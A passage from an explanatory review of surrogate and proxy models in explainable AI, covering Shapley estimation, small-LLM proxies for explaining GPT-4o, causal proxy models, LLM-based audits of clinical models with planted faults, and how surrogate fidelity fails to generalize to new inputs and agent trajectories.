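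The method was compared with three established estimators on eight datasets, using 40 queries per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley values, divided by the squared length of the vector of true values. The last column gives the square root of this error, which is easier to interpret.

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
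| Permutation SHAP (adds features in random orders) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP (KernelSHAP with better-chosen queries) | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Linear surrogate with correction | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Tree surrogate with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The tree version's squared error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Measured as distance, without squaring, its error was smaller than that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method, by a little less than half. For a broader family of scores that weight the groups differently, its squared error was 390 times lower than the best earlier estimator's.

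That last figure comes from datasets with at least 30 features, where Witter and colleagues used random forests as the black box so they could compute the true values. Trees may be good at imitating other trees, but that can't explain most of the gain, because the squared error was still 243 times lower on the smaller datasets, where the black box was a neural network. The method does worse when the surrogate fits poorly. With only a few queries per feature, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

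*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar surrogate on large language models but leaves out the correction. It hides random sets of words in a text and records the model's output each time. It then fits boosted trees, which are many small trees added together, to predict that output from the remaining words. From these trees it extracts interactions, which are groups of words with a joint effect like that of the term 30ab in the lender's formula. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features among 100. On sentiment classification and matching images to captions, ProxySPEX reached the same fidelity as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

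The saving is possible because when several words have a strong joint effect on these models, smaller groups of the same words usually have one too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of the cases that Butler and colleagues checked. Boosted trees find such nested patterns easily. Across four datasets, the surrogate reproduced the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than a linear formula with no interactions.

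They measure faithfulness by R-squared over randomly masked texts, which has the same weakness as any other average. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add that even a perfect extraction would return the trees' interactions, not the language model's. Their own method, ProxySHAP, adds the correction and applies it to both interactions and single features.

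Across 54 datasets, the correction reliably reduced the error for single features. For interactions, it sometimes made the estimate worse, because it replaces a fixed error in the surrogate with random error from sampling. For groups of k features out of n, with k at least 2, the upper bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1)/m, where m is the number of queries. Keeping this bound small requires m to be much larger than 20 for pairs among 20 features, and much larger than 10,000 for groups of three among 100 features.

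Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for cases with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries far exceeds n^(k−1). They tested it on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, by explaining pairs among 60 to 72 image patches and words. In that test, the correction made the computation take about 10 times as long and did not improve the estimate. An uncorrected surrogate can thus be more accurate when queries are scarce, but it is not guaranteed to reach the right answer for f as the number of queries grows.

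## What tests of surrogates and proxy models have found

Bounds on Shapley values cover only the worst case, so researchers have to measure how far the explanations of a model and its copy usually differ. They first need to decide what makes an explanation taken from a copy correct. The test could be whether it predicts the original's outputs, leads to changes that improve the original, reveals the original's faults or identifies the inputs that the original uses. An explanation that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another.

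### Small language models in place of large ones

Explaining a large language model through queries is expensive. LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered copies of a prompt to explain one answer, so explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts takes about 50,000 queries. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at over $100 and proposes running LIME or KernelSHAP on a small model instead, then using the result to explain the large one.

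The small model serves as a proxy for the large one without being trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues used 12 existing models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and seven versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They relied on earlier findings that different language models often respond alike to similar inputs. This isn't guaranteed for any particular pair of models, so they screened each proxy in two steps.

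They carry out the task-level screening once for each task. They draw inputs on which the two models give the same answer and explain each input twice, once through each model. Each explanation contains a linear formula that predicts a label for any altered copy of the input. Its fidelity q is the share of altered copies for which it predicts the large model's label correctly. They then compute

d = q(proxy) − 0.9 · q(direct)

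If the direct explanation predicts 92% of GPT-4o's labels and the proxy's explanation predicts 85%, d is 0.85 − 0.828, or 0.022. Sampling continues until the 99% confidence interval for the average d is entirely above or below zero, or until 50 inputs have been sampled. The proxy passes only if the whole interval is above zero.

The input-level screening applies to every prompt the user wants explained. If the two models answer a prompt differently, the user explains the large model directly, at full cost.

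The main tests covered 2,210 sentences that the models had to label as positive or negative, 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions in five subjects, and 200 open questions. For the open questions, LIME and KernelSHAP explained how similar the model's answer stayed when parts of the prompt were missing. Liu and colleagues report that the proxies reached over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations at an 88.2% lower cost. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed the task-level screening were suitable, but with LIME the screening also rejected roughly a fifth of the suitable proxies on the sentences and exam questions.

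The saving of about 88% applies to GPT-4o, the most expensive of the 12 models, and it depends on the task. With LIME, the best proxy available through a paid service saved 90% on the sentences, 87% on the open questions and 79% on the exam questions. Running the proxy locally reduced its cost further, but about 18% of the original bill remained on the exam questions because the user still has to query GPT-4o for the screening and whenever the models disagree. Savings are smaller for cheaper target models, averaging 45% on the exam questions for GPT-4o mini.

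Screening matters because some small models are very poor proxies. The smallest Qwen's LIME explanations predicted that model's own labels on 98.8% of the altered sentences, but predicted GPT-4o's labels on only 26.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The smallest Qwen probably gives nearly every altered sentence the same label, so its behaviour is easy to explain even though it is useless as a proxy.

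### What the fidelity score leaves out

The figure of over 90% covers only inputs on which the two models agree, and this restriction can make a large difference. On chemistry questions, LIME explanations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's labels on 58.6% of the altered copies. Excluding questions that the two models answered differently raised this to 73.4%. Direct explanations of the Qwen and Llama models scored between 86% and 90% on chemistry. If direct explanations of GPT-4o did about as well, this proxy fell short of the 90% threshold on chemistry even after the exclusion, and an average over several subjects would not show this.

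The restriction is reasonable in practice, because the user explains the remaining inputs directly. But those may be the inputs people most want explained, since the small model is likely to give a different answer when GPT-4o gives an unusual one.

The score also measures only whether the formulas predict the right labels, and formulas with very different coefficients can predict the same labels. Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "acting", each either present (1) or absent (0), and that a result above 0.5 means "positive":

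direct explanation: 0.20 + 0.70 · superb + 0.04 · acting

proxy's explanation: 0.45 + 0.10 · superb − 0.04 · acting

Both formulas predict "positive" exactly when "superb" is present, so the proxy's explanation is as faithful as the direct one when judged by labels alone. But it gives "superb" a seventh of the weight that the direct explanation does, and it gets the sign for "acting" wrong.

In a real example from the experiments, KernelSHAP explanations of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted that model's labels on 60.1% of the altered sentences. Explanations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the same Qwen labels on 75.7%. If the score measured whether attributions match, no other model's explanation could score higher than the model's own. The result also weakens the 90% threshold, which is easier to meet when the direct explanations are poor.

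All 12 models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. The screening tests each pair of models anew, so it doesn't depend on those percentages. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be worse stand-ins for large ones on problems that need complex reasoning. For those problems, the method would use the large model more often, which would protect fidelity but reduce the saving.

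### Acting on a proxy's explanation

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps the user improve the large model's results. People often include worked examples in a prompt, and each example adds to the cost of every query. Liu and colleagues used KernelSHAP to score the examples and removed the least important ones first, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance with the full set. They repeated this 15 times for each of eight tasks. The averages over the tasks were:

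| How the examples were chosen for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua (an existing compression method) | 50.3% |
| AttnComp (an existing compression method) | 50.6% |
| Proxy's explanation | 55.4% |
| Direct explanation of GPT-4o | 60.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe the proxy's result as 91.7% of the direct explanation's. Random removal achieves 76% by the same measure, so the comparison overstates how well the proxy did. By a fairer measure, the proxy kept about 65% of the direct explanation's advantage over random removal. The proxy is still useful, because it removed more examples than either existing method.

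In the other test, Liu and colleagues added poisoned examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. On a sentiment task, accuracy rose to 94.0% with the proxy's scores and 94.2% with direct scores, compared with 87.1% for random removal. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the figures were 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%. On both tasks, the proxy kept over 90% of the direct scores' advantage over random removal.

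The proxies may have done better on poisoned examples because removing them requires only the sign of each score, while compressing a prompt requires the examples to be ranked correctly. Two models can easily both score an example as harmful but rank two helpful examples differently. In both tests, the user could also check the proxy's results by measuring GPT-4o's accuracy after the change, so they didn't have to trust the proxy.

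### Predicting the effect of a change

LIME and Shapley values usually score individual words or examples. People may want to know about broader concepts, such as how a model's rating of a restaurant review would change if the food had been bad. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train copies of a model to answer such questions.

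They tested the copies on CEBaB, a benchmark built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance) and tried to keep everything else the same, which produced a total of 15,089 texts. The black boxes were four language models of different designs, each trained to predict a rating from one to five stars. If x is the original review and x′ is the version with bad food, the measured effect of the food on black box f is

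f(x′) − f(x)

where each output is a list of five scores, one for each rating.

The copy g has to predict this effect without seeing x′. Wu and colleagues train it on a weighted sum of two losses:

factual loss = CE( f(x), g(x) )

counterfactual loss = CE( f(x′), g(x with the instruction "food: negative") )

CE stands for cross-entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The factual loss trains the copy by ordinary imitation. The counterfactual loss trains the copy, given the unchanged review and an instruction, to return what the black box returns for the rewritten review.

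The two variants of the method differ in how the copy receives the instruction. In the input-based variant, the instruction is an extra token added to the review. In the hidden-state variant, Wu and colleagues reserve a block of the copy's internal values for each aspect (192 values in BERT, one of the four models). They run the copy on another review with bad food, take the values in the food block and paste them into the copy's run on the original review. These pasted values are the only sign that the food has changed, so training forces the copy to store its information about food in that block.

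Wu and colleagues score an explanation by the distance between the measured effect, f(x′) − f(x), and the predicted effect, g(x with the instruction) − f(x). Because f(x) cancels out, the main error measures how well the copy predicts the black box's output for the rewritten review. This is also a fidelity test, but it uses changed inputs rather than the original data.

For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74. Both variants had an error of 0.45 when trained on 19,684 pairs built from the rewritten reviews. Rewriting is expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried replacing x′ with another customer's review that matched the original on every aspect except the one they wanted to change. With 74,574 such pairs, the input-based variant had an error of 0.63, so the quality of the changed examples mattered more than their number.

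Ordinary imitation was not enough to produce accurate explanations. An earlier method called S-Learner predicts the four aspects from the text, then uses a simple formula to predict the black box's output from those aspects. Its error for BERT was 0.74, and adding the rewritten reviews to its training data reduced this only to 0.73. Wu and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to training the copy on the black box's response to each change.

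Another method needs no copy of the black box. GPT-3, an older language model, rewrites the review, and the black box then rates the result. With human-written examples in its prompt, this method had an error of 0.43 on GPT-2, compared with 0.41 for the hidden-state copy. On an LSTM, an older type of network, its error was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the copy. It did worse when the examples in the prompt came from other customers' reviews. Someone who can query the black box and has a good way of rewriting texts may therefore gain little from training a copy.

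Wu and colleagues also suggest that the copy could replace the black box. Trained on the rewritten reviews, the hidden-state copies predicted the true ratings about as well as the originals, with F1 scores of 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.59, compared with 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The copies also gave more accurate explanations of their own outputs than of the originals' outputs. For BERT, the error was 0.38 for the copy's outputs and 0.45 for the original's.

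Such a replacement wouldn't satisfy Rudin, because the copy is still a large neural network. It also answers questions only about the four aspects it was trained on, and its answers contain some errors even about its own behaviour. An outsider couldn't build it this way, because Wu and colleagues start each copy from the black box's own weights. This gives the copy a large head start, so the results don't show how well a copy trained from queries alone would do.

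### Looking for planted faults

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has something wrong with it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this by planting the faults themselves. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, to train models that predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. With four kinds of model and two outcomes, they had eight clean models. They then made three faulty versions of each:

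- one that lowers the predicted log-odds by 1 for a particular group, such as women with loss of half the visual field
- one that reverses the effect of a known risk factor, such as drowsiness
- one with a sudden jump of 1 in the log-odds above some age, blood pressure or delay before enrolment

A change of 1 in the log-odds is large. It turns a predicted risk of 50% into one of 27% or 73%.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were faulty. It could run calculations and query the models on any patients it invented, but it could not see the models' code or weights. In each run it had to write a surrogate, list the model's problems in a form a program could check, and list relationships a doctor would not expect. The surrogate was a formula made of linear terms, terms that start at a chosen threshold, and products of two inputs.

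The surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.976 against the audited models' log-odds, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate fitted by an analyst. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that nobody could read such a formula at a glance. By the definitions used for surrogates, a formula of that length is closer to a proxy model than to an interpretable one, even though each term is simple.

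The language model found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the sample is effectively 24 faulty models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The only fault it missed was the smallest reversal.

| Kind of model | Language model's R-squared | Analyst's R-squared | Faults found | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
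| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves for single inputs and pairs) | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

Detection wasn't better here when fidelity was higher. The language model missed one fault in a logistic regression, the kind of model the surrogates copied best, but found every fault in the neural networks, which the surrogates copied worst. Liu and Yang don't report a correlation between fidelity and detection, and one missed fault isn't enough to estimate it.

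The analyst's surrogate gives clearer evidence that high fidelity doesn't guarantee detection. It contained only two products of inputs, fixed in advance, and neither matched any of the eight planted groups, so it had no term for those faults. Its R-squared was still at least 0.904 on every model, because each group contained only 6% to 13% of the patients. An auditor who accepted a surrogate because its R-squared was above 0.9 could miss all eight faults.

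Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail a check against the audited model, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports failed. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass, such as a slight jump in risk at some age. The two kinds of model with the most reports, explainable boosting machines and boosted trees, contain many small jumps because they build their predictions from steps. Other failed reports described features that held only for some patients. Liu and Yang could not find the remaining 164 (15% of the checkable reports) in the model at all.

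In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted fault was the first problem on the list. That would help an auditor who already knew the model was faulty. On clean models, however, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed wasn't in the model. An auditor therefore can't tell from the order of the list whether the model has a serious fault, but can find out by querying the model, because each report describes a specific pattern in its outputs.

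The result also depends on the faults being large and of known types. The instructions named the three types of problem to look for but didn't mention that anyone had planted faults. A purpose-written program that also used only queries found all 24 faults, and none of its reports failed the check. However, its designers knew what they had planted and used the same measures as the check. Liu and Yang note that the study doesn't show what a language model would find if nobody told it what kind of fault to expect.

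The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random. A model can learn noise from its training data, and an accurate description of the model will then include that noise.

### Naming the inputs that the original uses

All these tests compare an explanation with a model's outputs or the accuracy of those outputs. Testing whether an explanation lists the inputs a model relies on requires access to the model's internals. *Interpreting Random Forests*, by Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), reports such a test for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A forest is too large to read as a whole, but a program can record which variables its trees use.

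Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of turning a forest into something simpler, using 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets. Some of the methods train a readable model on the forest's predictions, as most surrogates do. Others select or build a tree that resembles the forest's own trees, or extract rules from them. The researchers measured how well each result matched the forest's predictions and the variables the forest uses, and how complex it was. In the simulations, they also knew which variables affected the outcome and which were noise.

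The method that best matched the forest's predictions was often different from the one that best matched its use of variables. For numerical outcomes, the strongest general method for matching predictions was SLIM, which divides the cases into groups and fits a linear formula to each. NodeHarvest and SIRUS, which extract rules from the forest, matched its structure well. For classification, a rule-extraction method called inTrees did best overall on the real datasets. In the simulations, however, the closest match to the forest's use of variables was a single tree from the forest, the one most similar on average to the others. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

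As with the lender's two identical income records, a surrogate can reproduce the forest's predictions from a related variable. The single tree partly avoids this problem because it is part of the forest, but it can be deep and may contain splits on noise variables. An outsider couldn't use it because selecting it requires access to all the trees.

A method for graph neural networks is meant to produce matching explanations in another way. These networks classify graphs, such as molecules, in which bonds connect atoms. An explanation of one prediction is a small set of connections that is enough to produce it. To find this set, explanation software usually gives each connection a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to remove as much of the graph as possible while keeping the prediction.

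Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, point out that most graph neural networks were trained only on connections that are either present or absent. In one of their test sets, the correct label depends on whether a graph contains a house shape or a ring. One network classified a graph from this set correctly, but got it wrong when the shape's connections had a weight of 0.9 and all the others 0.3. The important connections were still the strongest, but the network had not been trained on partial weights. Explaining the original network directly can therefore give a poor result, because the explanation method depends on the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs.

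Their remedy is to train a second network on both ordinary and weighted graphs, and to explain that network instead. They start with a large set of important connections, use it to create weighted graphs for training, and then look for a smaller set, over at most three rounds. They report that this produces better explanations on five benchmark datasets, and that the second network keeps both the predictions and the explanatory structures of the original.

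This evidence is indirect because the second network learns from the true labels of the graphs, not from the original's outputs, and is supposed to behave differently from the original on weighted graphs. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the two networks almost surely share an explanation. Both must make nearly as few errors as any classifier could, and the task must have only one correct explanation for each graph. The uniqueness condition excludes cases like the two income records, where either record would be enough. The accuracy condition excludes networks with serious faults, which auditors most need to explain.

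### Which explanations carried over

Explanations carried over best when they amounted to predictions about the original's outputs that could be tested on it. The proxy then suggested what to check, and the evidence came from the original. GPT-4o's accuracy confirmed that removing poisoned examples had helped. Rewritten reviews showed how far off the causal proxies' predictions were. Queries to the stroke models could confirm or reject each reported fault.

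It is less certain that attributions carried over from the copies to the original models. Explanations from small language models predicted most of the large models' labels, but only on inputs where the two models agreed, and predicting labels doesn't test whether the individual attribution scores were right. The strongest reason for doubt comes from the random forests, where researchers could see which variables the original model used. The surrogates that best matched its predictions didn't always use the same variables.

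A high fidelity score is therefore a weak reason to accept a claim about a particular group or variable based on a copy. The claim remains a hypothesis until someone tests it with a query to the original model that could prove it wrong.

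## Whether agreement holds outside the data used to check it

A query to the original model can settle one claim at a time, but people who read a surrogate usually rely on a fidelity score measured on one set of inputs when they apply the explanation to others. Premise 2, that a copy can match f as closely as we like, then has to hold on inputs nobody has checked. The approximation theorems don't guarantee this for a copy fitted to a sample, so the best evidence comes from testing copies on familiar inputs and then on new kinds of input.

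### Simplified networks on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and then simplified one part of each. The simplified copies kept the rest of the original network, an advantage that a surrogate built without access to the model's internals doesn't have. The results are therefore a reason for caution about such surrogates, but they don't measure how well those surrogates match a model on new data.

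The first task used strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. After "([])[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". To get this right, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 strings and scored it only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

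The trained network finds the open bracket through "attention". It computes a vector of 32 numbers for the current position, compares this with a vector for each earlier position, and draws most heavily on the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- keeping only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the vectors from 1,000 training strings
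- grouping those vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster
- drawing only on the single best-matching position, called "one-hot attention", which needs no data to set up

| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Fewer directions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar nesting patterns with different brackets | Perfect | Close match to the original | Close match |
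| New nesting patterns | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |

With only four directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. Someone who trusted that figure would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns. With one-hot attention, they would have slightly overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

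Matching brackets always have an even number of characters between them, so whether a bracket's depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the vectors. The simplified networks often picked a position that was off by an even number, which suggests that they kept this feature but lost finer information about depth. Knowing whether the depth was odd or even was enough for familiar strings. With eight directions, the simplified network still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

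Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions, then simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified versions consistently agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. For one component, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly.

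Only some new kinds of input caused a gap, and an auditor would have struggled to predict which. Deeper nesting in Java functions made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. In a third task, which turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified networks coped with a verb in new combinations but did slightly worse on longer sequences.

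Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But the simplification will still drop a feature that accounts for little of the variation, even if that feature matters for new inputs. The networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying several components at once could increase the differences.

### Later evidence

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested an ordinary surrogate, fitted only to a model's outputs. He trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula's R-squared against the network was about 0.65 for both the middle incomes and the top 10%, but 0.289 for the bottom 10%. For the top 10%, the formula's typical error on the true prices was about 9% smaller than the network's, so anyone using the formula to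 judge the network's accuracy there would have been too optimistic.

Two studies from 2026 extend the question to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which re-express a language model's internal values as combinations of a few readable features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that new kinds of text can change which directions the model's internal values mainly occupy, while the autoencoder or transcoder still describes the old ones. They measured how much the model's prediction error changed when the autoencoder's or transcoder's output replaced the real values. For GPT-2 with a transcoder, on prompts designed to provoke false answers, the change was 0.0473. Adapting the transcoder to about 2,000 internal vectors from the new text cut this to 0.0014. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B,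 adapting a sparse autoencoder only reduced the change from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Adaptation requires access to the model's internals and a sample of the new text.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that researchers usually check such explainers only on unaltered text. They found that replacing words with synonyms can change which features are active. Some of this instability comes from the original model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, so a changed explanation is not always wrong. Retraining one explainer to account for altered inputs lowered the proven upper limit on its mismatch with the original model by about 90%.

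### How small disagreements grow in agents

If a copy of an agent takes control, it can create its own unfamiliar inputs because its actions affect what it encounters next, whereas a loan model's answer doesn't affect which applicant comes next.

Suppose a decision tree chooses the same action as a driving controller in 99.9% of the situations the controller gets into. While the controller drives, the tree disagrees about once in 1,000 steps. If the tree drives, its first disagreement may take the car somewhere the controller never goes, and so somewhere missing from the tree's training data. In the worst case, the tree then disagrees at every later step. With a disagreement rate of ε on the controller's own path, the expected number of disagreements in T steps is

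Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], summed from t = 1 to T

because the bracket is the probability that the first disagreement has happened by step t. For ε = 0.001, the total is about 5 in 100 steps and 368 in 1,000 steps. Making the journey ten times as long produces about 75 times as many disagreements.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the copy's total penalty over T steps exceeds the original's by at most T²ε, where ε is the copy's error rate in the situations the original encounters. In some problems the excess does grow with the square of T.

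Their remedy, DAgger, lets the copy act and records what the original would have done in each situation the copy reached. It adds these records to the training data, retrains the copy and repeats. Let ε now be the disagreement rate on the copy's own path, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the excess if the original takes over afterwards. The excess is then at most uTε. This bound grows in proportion to T if the original can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but u can be as large as T if it can't.

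DAgger is still a standard remedy in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no learner can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can choose its queries. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure, according to a proof cited in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). The problem seems milder with a fixed list of actions.

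### Fidelity on whose path?

Bewley points out that a copy of an agent has at least two fidelity scores, one for the situations the original encounters and one for those the copy encounters when it acts. The first is the natural choice for explaining decisions the original has already made, and the copy's errors don't compound in that case because it never takes control. The second matters when someone lets the copy act in order to predict where the original would end up.

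Bewley gives examples of surrogates trained for one aim and tested for another. In one, Coppens and others fitted trees to data from an agent's own play in a Mario game. When the trees played the game, their score levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and doubling the size of the largest tree did not raise it. Nageshrao and others compared a car-following controller with its rule-based copy by plotting their actions over time. But once the cars they drive have drifted apart, the two may act differently at the same moment because they face different situations.

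In a third case, Bastani and others trained a tree on situations along the path the tree itself takes. Bewley says they then used the tree to prove that the original model was stable. A proof about the tree applies to the original only where the two agree, and Bewley doubts this step because the situations the tree was trained on may not be typical of those the original meets.

In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) built trees to copy two hand-written controllers for simulated traffic. One controller was a tree with 39 leaves, so an exact copy was possible. The other used continuous feedback, and the accuracy of its copies levelled off at about 97.5%. Bewley later reported that the largest trees had over 99.9% test accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

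"Crashes" here includes stalls, when traffic comes to a standstill. Bewley and colleagues tentatively suggest that smaller trees change a car's acceleration less often, which makes traffic smoother. Failures were rare, so chance could also explain the result. Over a wide range of tree sizes, failures averaged one or two in 100 runs for the first controller and three or four for the second.

These figures also suggest that compounding was mild. Each run had 11 vehicles and up to 1,000 steps, so 100 runs contained up to 1.1 million decisions. A 0.1% disagreement rate would mean up to about 1,100 disagreements, nearly all of them harmless. The case shows that fidelity and safe driving are different, but it does not show that small disagreements usually end in disaster.

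A less quoted result from the same experiment is more relevant to premise 2. Trees trained only on the smallest of five tracks did badly on the others, while trees trained only on the largest did well. The smallest track probably had too few arrangements of vehicles to show how the controllers behave.

### Querying where surrogates disagree

One remedy is to query the model where the surrogate is least certain. Suppose the lender's formula is f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, and every past applicant has either both income and savings or neither. The surrogates 60a, 60b and 30a + 30b all fit those applicants perfectly, but for someone with an income and no savings they predict 60, 0 and 30. Because the predictions differ, the auditor queries f on this case. It returns 10, which refutes all three surrogates.

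The method fails when the candidates share a mistake. An auditor who considered only formulas based on savings would have seen no spread and made no query. The method also requires query access to f.

For local explanations, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose a method that samples more densely around the case and fits a nonlinear formula. Its error was on average 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method with similar sampling. However, they measured this on fresh samples from the same neighbourhood, and the no-free-lunch theorem is a reason not to assume that such a result holds in another neighbourhood. On one dataset, the error in the predicted probability rose from 0.003 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.226 in the widest.

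### Reporting fidelity by region

Measuring fidelity separately for each group of inputs would have exposed the problem with Eshbaugh's low-income houses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites studies that already report fidelity for each class, for each rule or within a neighbourhood.

R-squared can be misleading in such comparisons because it depends on how much the original's outputs vary within each group. Suppose a surrogate is typically off by £30,000 in two groups of houses. If the original's predictions have a standard deviation of £50,000 in one group and £35,000 in the other, R-squared is 0.64 in the first and 0.27 in the second, even though the errors are equally large. This could explain some of the drop that Eshbaugh attributes to the network's nonlinear behaviour. Reports that give R-squared by region should therefore also give the error in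 the original's units.

Regional scores cover only the regions someone thought to test. Friedman and colleagues found their gaps because they had designed the new inputs. One-hot attention passed their tests on new nesting patterns and failed only on deeper nesting, so an auditor who stopped after testing the new patterns would have approved it.

### Withholding the explanation

The last remedy is to withhold an explanation whenever the surrogate and the original disagree about the case. Liu and colleagues use the same test to screen language-model proxies. LIME and Shapley values also use altered, often unrealistic versions of the case, and the test does not check whether the two models agree on those.

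The two models can also agree by chance. The surrogate disagreed with the black box on 84 of 200 applicants without a steady income. If it matches the black box reliably for some of these applicants and only half the time for the rest, the second group must contain about 168 people, and the surrogate matches the black box on about 84 of them by chance. Withholding explanations only where the models disagree would leave 116 explanations, about 84 of them based on chance matches. The auditor would do better to withhold explanations from all 200 applicants and tell them why.

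If the model is an agent, an auditor could stop a simulated run of the surrogate at its first disagreement with the original. This would keep the surrogate on the original's path, but the auditor would have to query the original at every step, and with that access could simulate the original instead.

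## Whether two models with the same outputs work the same way

Even a copy that matched a black box on every input might compute its answers differently. For example, two programs can both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first starts a total at 0 and uses a loop to add 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The second calculates n(n + 1)/2. For n = 10, both return 55.

A method that satisfies premise 4 explains a model by its outputs alone, so it must give the same explanation for both programs. LIME and Shapley values can't distinguish the programs because both methods use only n and the sum.

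The programs behave differently when we interfere with a step. If we reset the loop's total to 0 just after it has added 5, the answer is 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10, or 40. The formula program has no running total to reset. It computes the product 10 × 11 = 110, which the loop never computes, and if we change that product to 100, the formula program returns 50.

The difference can matter even to someone who never reads the code. Suppose both programs run on a machine whose numbers go back to 0 after 255. The loop gives correct answers up to n = 22, where the sum is 253. The formula program fails at n = 16, because 16 × 17 is 272, which the machine stores as 16, so it returns 8 instead of 136. Tests on every n up to 15 would show no difference between the programs, but someone who read the code could predict where their outputs would differ.

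Neural networks can differ in the same way. One network might return 2 · max(0, x) from a single ReLU unit, while another adds the outputs of two units that each return max(0, x). Their outputs are equal for every x, but deleting one unit makes the first network always return 0 and only halves the output of the second. This counts against Dong and colleagues' suspicion that a ReLU network has no inner mechanism beyond the function it computes.

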